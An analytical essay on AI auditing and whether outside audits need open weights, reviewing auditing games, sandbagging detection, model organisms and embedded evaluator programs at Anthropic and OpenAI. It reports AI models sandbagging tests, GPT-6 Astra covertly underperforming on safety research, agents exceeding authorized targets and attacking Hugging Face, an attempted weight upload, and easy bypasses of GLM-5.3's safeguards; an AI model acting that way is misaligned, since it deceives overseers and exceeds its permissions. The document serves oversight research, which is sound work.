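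The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had an extra tool. It investigated each target 16 times in each of 13 configurations. A run counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
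| Prefilling, plain text completion or sampling the user's side, each used directly | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Sampling the user's side, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Plain text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues gave slightly different figures of about 37% for the baseline and more than 50% for the two best tools.

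The paper classes the three best tools as black-box, but all three need sampling access, and a hosted chat service may not support any of them.

The rise from 35.5% to 58.0% still doesn't isolate the effect of sampling access. When the agent used the same three techniques directly, it did no better than with ordinary chat. It improved only when a second model wrote batches of up to 100 prompts, and the researchers didn't test ordinary chat with a second model writing prompts in this way. The closest comparison is the automated conversations, but most of their scenarios were about sabotage, which had little to do with the 14 behaviors. Mass prompting through a hosted API might have closed some of the gap.

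For one behavior, sampling access clearly gave the auditor information that chat didn't. The models that praised only Anthropic researchers behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor using only chat would have had to guess that the user's employer mattered. When these models wrote the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool and the second model's help, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

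Tools that read or changed activations had mixed results. The best was the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the paper reports that the auditor succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle and 1 of 16 without it (the March summary gave 88% and 0%). But prefilling and text completion with a second model's help each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, so the auditor didn't need the model's activations.

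On average, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing. They lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger protection.

The test may understate what white-box access can do. Three of the five tools, including the oracle, used activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts involved an Anthropic researcher, the activations might have contained no trace of the special treatment. A person with the weights can choose which text to run through the model, as the fastest team in Anthropic's game did. They can also fine-tune the model, which AuditBench didn't test.

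### When the evidence is there and the auditor misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained useful clues, without asking the agent to do anything with them. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never called the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

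In other cases the agent saw a clue and misread it. One model, for example, cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for cheating.

Extra tools could make an audit worse. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its limited effort investigating these false confessions. A person with the weights can do everything a hosted customer can, so deeper access should not reduce what they find if they have unlimited time and good judgment, but the agent had neither. The researchers expect that more capable agents may need less help to use the same tools.

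### Deciding which models are hiding something

The UK's AI Security Institute asked its auditors to detect sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on a test on purpose. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities could appear safer than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. The red team could restore their full performance, so it knew how much they were underperforming. The other three did not sandbag, though some had harmless habits meant to mislead the auditors.

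The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and training probes on the models' activations. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
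| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling every model honest. In the first phase it named Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". The team's probabilities are probably exaggerated, because it had to assign at least 90% to each sandbagger to win.

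Even the improvement from one to two is weaker than it sounds. The rules counted any score up to 50% as a verdict of honest, so a score of 49% was right for Maple and wrong for Oak. With fine-tuning access, the team caught Cedar but abandoned its earlier, correct verdict on Oak.

Yew shows how much the auditors' expectations mattered. It was a copy of the small Llama model they already had as a trusted reference, but with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a model that looked that large to do better, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

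Fine-tuning was effective at restoring hidden ability. The blue team trained the suspect model repeatedly on a stronger model's correct solution to a single test question and kept the version that improved most. This restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to do the same with Oak on the security test where Oak was sandbagging. Instead, the team trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on the security test and became less suspicious of Oak. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single example from that test, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

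But honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, as did the trusted Llama model on a reasoning test. Keeping the most improved version would tend to inflate the gains of every model, honest or not. The size of a gain is also a poor guide to how much a model was hiding, because Oak's score rose by only 13 points when the red team restored its full performance.

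An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can train it on an example of a good solution and measure how well it then performs. They may not need to determine whether the model was sandbagging. This works only for tasks with a known good solution, and it requires permission to train the model.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that the researchers tried ten methods during and after the game, and that the black-box ones were largely ineffective. The more promising ones, such as fine-tuning on an example and using probes, need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. Probes had pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but the blue team didn't rely on them, partly because they also reacted to the harmless habits. Human auditors can therefore also fail to use good evidence.

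### Which access helped with which behavior

The games' results on black-box methods seem to conflict partly because the games set different tasks. In Anthropic's game and AuditBench, every model had something to find, and wrong guesses carried little penalty. The sandbagging game penalized false alarms. Taylor and Bloom, two of its researchers, point out that finding an unknown objective means choosing among many hypotheses, while detecting sandbagging means weighing the evidence for one. A tool that raises many suspicions can help with the first task but ruin the second by causing false alarms.

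The behaviors also differed in how they appeared. If a model flatters everyone, the flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, so access to its activations adds little. If a behavior depends on who is asking, the auditor first has to find the trigger, and letting the model write the user's side can suggest one. An underperforming model may give ordinary wrong answers that contain no clue, which is why fine-tuning did so much better than reading transcripts. In Anthropic's game, activations were most useful for finding out why a known behavior occurred.

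Missing information sometimes limits auditors more than lack of access does. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes tests of models trained to favor a particular party. None of the five black-box techniques detected the loyalty when auditors didn't know whom the model favored, even if they knew what triggered the behavior. Each test used only 30 replies, so zero detections in a single test would be compatible with a detection rate of up to about 10%, but every technique had zero detections on every trained model. These results don't show that white-box tools would have succeeded.

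### Do implanted behaviors resemble real ones?

Researchers put all these behaviors into the models deliberately, usually with extra training on a narrow subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models and found that comparing a model's activations with those of the original could reveal the subject of the extra training. A behavior learned in ordinary training might leave no such trace, in which case white-box tools would perform worse in real audits than in auditing games.

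Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this concern on small models with harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military conversations. They installed each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied greatly.

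In the most realistic version, the researchers built the quirk into one of the original training stages of OLMo, whose training data is public. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models 10.8% of the time, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the training methods. The strongest results also generally required a copy of the model from before the quirk was added, which auditors of a real model often don't have.

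Artificial training can also make an audit unrealistically hard. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes published models that were so badly damaged by training to answer only "yes" or "no" that they gave no explanation when asked for one. If an auditor learns nothing by questioning such a model, that is weak evidence about how well questioning works on a normal one.

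Wang and colleagues trained models with one of three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. All three white-box tools they tried helped the agent find the racial bias. On models with a bias about age, steering the models toward honesty lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Ordinary questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, so the value of deeper access depended partly on how much the model already revealed.

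The sandbagging models may have been harder to detect than real ones in some ways and easier in others. Taylor and Bloom note that a real sandbagger would probably have to reason about when to underperform, and its reasoning text might reveal this. It might also resist the training that restored Cedar's and Oak's abilities so easily.

Political censorship in Chinese open-weight models offers a more natural test because nobody created it for an auditing experiment, though developers probably trained much of it in on purpose. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues tested ways to get accurate answers from two Qwen3 models on 90 questions and checked the responses against more than 1,500 facts. The most reliable methods were plain text completion, putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model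 on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The paper reports that the strongest methods also worked on DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a much larger Qwen model, although none eliminated false answers.

Some of these methods need very little access, since even a customer of a hosted service can put examples in a prompt. To detect false answers, the researchers asked the censored model to judge its own replies, which worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes on the activations were about as accurate and took less compute to run.

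This task was easier than an auditing game in one important way, because the researchers already knew which subjects the models censored. Their choice of questions also affected which methods did well, because they favored questions the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones the models always refused. With the refused questions, they would have expected abliteration, which requires the weights, to do much better than the other methods.

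## Are open weights necessary for external auditing?

In an auditing game, the organizers decide how much access each auditor gets. With a real model, the developer decides. But if the developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can examine the model without asking permission.

Taken literally, the claim that external audits need open weights is false. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. The public could download none of them. A weaker claim is easier to defend, namely that open weights allow scrutiny that no safer arrangement has matched. It needs four premises:

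1. Many of the behaviors that matter come from the weights.
2. Outsiders find problems that developers miss or don't publish.
3. What outsiders learn from open models also applies to closed ones.
4. No safer arrangement gives outsiders equal scrutiny.

### Behavior in the weights and behavior in the service

DeepSeek-R1's censorship and Qwen3-Coder's uneven code both appeared when researchers ran the models themselves, so some of the behavior that outsiders care about comes from the weights. But a hosted service adds memory, tools, system prompts and routing, and some failures occur only when the model is combined with these.

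In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users too much. The company later wrote that users' saved memories had made the flattery worse in some cases. Someone running the same weights without those memories would have missed that effect. A published copy of Claude Fable 5 would probably not have revealed Anthropic's covert limits either, because the service applied them only to certain requests.

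Weights alone are also not enough to investigate an incident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, what they could do depended on their tools and network connections as well as on the model. An outsider with the weights could have measured how readily the model attacks other systems in a simulated network, but would still have needed the companies' records to reconstruct what the agents did.

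Defenders of local testing can reply that a service is easier to understand one part at a time. A local tester can add a memory file, a search tool or a system prompt and measure what each one changes, which customers can't do when the provider controls all of them. Local tests can also go beyond plain chat. Cohere came across Qwen3.8's attempted upload while running the weights as an agent. But this approach works only for the parts of a service that outsiders can imitate. Someone still has to inspect the service itself to examine a routing rule or system prompt that the provider has never published.

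### Developers who report their own failures

Outsiders documented R1's political censorship and the weaker code that some Chinese models wrote for certain customers. The testing company Irregular also examined GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai, and found that it violated instructions in one set of evaluations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

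Some of the most awkward findings about closed models have come from their developers. Anthropic described its hidden limits on Fable 5 in the model's system card, and in November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that GPT-6 Astra had quietly done poor work on safety research.

Relying on disclosure lets the company choose both what to look for and how to word what it finds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of one statement. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the gain below a factor of two. In a private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that an overall gain above two seemed plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

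METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the evidence meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

So outsiders do add something, but in this case they added it by reading a confidential document. Claude's weights would have revealed almost nothing about the pace of research at Anthropic. Not every finding about open models depended on a download either, since Pan and Xu counted refusals through APIs. The second premise therefore supports external auditing much better than it supports open weights. Still, a download lets outsiders audit a model without an invitation and publish without anyone's approval.

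### From open models to closed ones

The strongest models are closed, so people can learn about them from an audit of open models only if the two kinds behave alike. That assumption calls for caution, because OpenAI's own results show that even two models from one company can differ sharply.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks described as capabilities research and about 10% on matched tasks described as safety research. Astra did not disclose that it was doing worse. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had practically no gap. Astra's weaker work went along with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks openly declining many of these tasks would arguably have been right.

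After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. If one company's models can lose one fault and gain another within a generation, how often a fault appears in Qwen or DeepSeek is poor evidence of how often it appears in Claude.

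An outsider wouldn't have needed the weights to detect Astra's gap. A customer could send the same tasks under both descriptions and compare the scores. If the graded items were independent, about 490 under each description would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 16% and 10% at the usual significance level. Thinking to make this comparison is harder than running it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and staff noticed it by watching Astra abandon working solutions.

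Explaining the gap takes deeper access. OpenAI had copies of the model from different stages of training, so it could see that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but it still didn't find the exact cause. With Astra's final weights, outsiders could look for a pattern in the activations that accompanies the ethical doubts, suppress it and see whether the work improves. To see how the gap developed, they would also need earlier copies of the model, which developers who publish weights usually don't release.

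Methods carry over from open models to closed ones better than measurements do. Arditi's team found a refusal direction in 13 open models, which is a good reason to look for one in a closed model. Researchers can also use open models to learn how often a method raises false alarms before anyone relies on it elsewhere. This is probably the best defense of the third premise, but it supports using open weights to develop audits of closed models, which someone with access to those models still has to carry out.

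### What invited auditors get

The main alternative to publishing weights is structured access, in which a developer gives chosen outsiders deeper access under agreed conditions. The "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues described is one example. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators can use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that it can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic says it can't publish all the evidence itself because some would help malicious actors and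 some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and less freedom to publish.

METR used this access in its first large assessment inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for over 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

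Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

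An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published without redactions, even though its stricter terms let Anthropic veto publication altogether. But its reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. The later team had much more confidential material, which gave Anthropic more to remove.

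OpenAI's program followed in November. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, instead describes separate assignments for four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo Research will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it occurs during internal use and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training.

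| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Internal tools and data, and interviews with employees | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
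| METR at OpenAI | A METR team | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | Raw reasoning from a handful of models, and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
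| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | The published model, but not the developer's records | The developer has no say in what testers publish |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions in public essential. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

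*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before it is published. Security researchers often give software companies this time, which makes sense when attackers could use a flaw at once. The case for a delay is weaker when assessors find that OpenAI's safety tests are badly designed, because publishing that would help attackers much less.

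Critics think the program falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She said only two of the organizations seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

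Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees with the critics on one point, that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and its choice of evaluators, but he thinks Altman's commitment has not been met and that Goodfire's role is close to contract work.

### How this compares with a download

Invited auditors can learn more about the company than people who only have the weights, but those people can do more to the model. Downloaded weights don't include the training checkpoints that METR will sample at OpenAI or the records of internal use that Apollo needs. But Transluce's published terms cover only raw reasoning, transcripts and the use of its own tests. They don't mention activations or fine-tuning, which was the most useful tool in the sandbagging game.

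Early access without the weights can leave an auditor with results that are hard to interpret. Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Transformer reports that the model remarked on being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo concluded that this limited what it could learn from the tests. With the weights, Apollo could have tried suppressing the activations linked to such remarks and running the tests again.

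**Independence.** METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, but it did accept free tokens, as it has from several AI companies. It is funded by donations and discloses conflicts of interest that it can't avoid. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, approves its staff and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted report.

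These safeguards make interference more visible, but the companies still choose whom to invite back. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 doesn't need Z.ai to invite them back, though they may have other interests. Hirundo, for example, sells edited versions of the models it criticizes.

A reader who doubts METR's estimate for Anthropic can't rerun the analysis. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, METR's Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions.

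Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that readers can tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones, and partly because companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. By this standard, the redacted assessment of Anthropic was much less useful to outsiders than to the people who wrote it.

Open weights let more people examine a model. Anthropic admitted six people from METR, while OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b drew more than 5,900 participants. A larger group can try more ideas and draw on more fields. But the number of people is a poor measure of an audit's quality. A few evaluators with training records may settle a question that thousands of people with only the finished weights could not, such as whether a behavior grew during one stage of training.

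The fourth premise is therefore partly right. So far, no other arrangement has combined the freedom, repeatability and wide participation that open weights allow. But invited auditors have access to evidence about how a company trains, tests and uses its models that no download provides.

### GLM-5.3 and the cost of release

A company can end an auditor's access, but it can't recall weights from everyone who has copied them or stop those people from removing the safeguards.

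Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, give a concrete example of this objection in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Anthropic had limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, the researchers found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had similar abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tried.

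*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known software flaw in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. On a second set of 100 tasks, the rates were 4% and 6%. Neither difference is large enough to show that Mythos Preview was better. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits if people regard open ones as dangerous. The US government's CAISI has less of a commercial stake, and twelve days earlier it had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The comparison of safeguards is between a hosted Claude model, which has filters around it, and a downloaded GLM-5.3, which has only the refusals in its weights. The result is a fair measure of what an attacker can get from each model, but weak evidence of how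 well each company trained its model to refuse.

Advocates of open weights dispute how much harm follows from releasing them. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on October 6 that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarizes the argument as a claim that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show that the release was safe, because attackers seldom announce which model they used and investigators can take months to work out how an attack happened.

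A second reply is that defenders benefit too, and Fasano and colleagues concede this. Hugging Face turned to the previous GLM model when the safeguards of American services interfered with its own investigation. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, values them because nobody can take them away or quietly change them, but acknowledges that this also makes GLM-5.3 hard to contain. Neither side has measured how many attacks the model has enabled or helped to prevent.

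As open models approach the capability of closed ones, they become better stand-ins for them in audits but also more useful to attackers. How far auditing alone can justify releasing a model's weights probably depends on the behavior being audited. Studies of political slant and memorized books benefit from many independent testers and don't require a model that can break into computers. Invited evaluators can measure hacking ability before release, so the need to audit that ability is a weak reason to publish the weights.

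### Between publishing and withholding

One compromise is to delay releasing the weights. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, and Solaiman, then an employee, was lead author on its report about the approach. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before publishing the weights, which gave the British and American institutes time for a preliminary assessment. The institutes would have had no power to stop the release if the results had been worse.

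Organizations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This suggests that defenders can find many flaws in a few months, but users remain exposed until someone fixes the flaws and they install the fixes. Delaying the release of a model's weights also has a drawback for auditors, because the developer's service may be running a different model by the time they can download the old one.

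Developers can also publish models once newer ones have replaced them. In August 2025, xAI released the weights of Grok 2 after moving on to Grok 4. An outdated model adds less to what attackers can already get elsewhere, and researchers can still use it to develop methods. But it can mislead auditors about the current model. If OpenAI had published GPT-5.6 Sol as a stand-in for GPT-6 Astra, auditors would have missed the drop in safety research. They would also have reported a tendency to exceed authorized targets that Astra did not show in OpenAI's test.

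Legal protection would help people who test closed models. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues called on AI companies to provide a "safe harbor", meaning a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. This would allow far more people to test models than any on-site program can accommodate, and it creates no new copies of the weights. But researchers still couldn't read activations or raw reasoning, or stop the provider from changing the model during a study.

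Structured access could also become easier to check. A company could preserve the checkpoint that one team examined and let a second team, chosen by someone else, repeat the work. Evaluators could publish more of their prompts, code and results, as Cotra recommends, though she acknowledges that METR shared neither its prompts nor its code when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Both measures take staff time, and giving more people deep access raises the risk of leaks, but neither requires the company to release its weights, which it couldn't undo.
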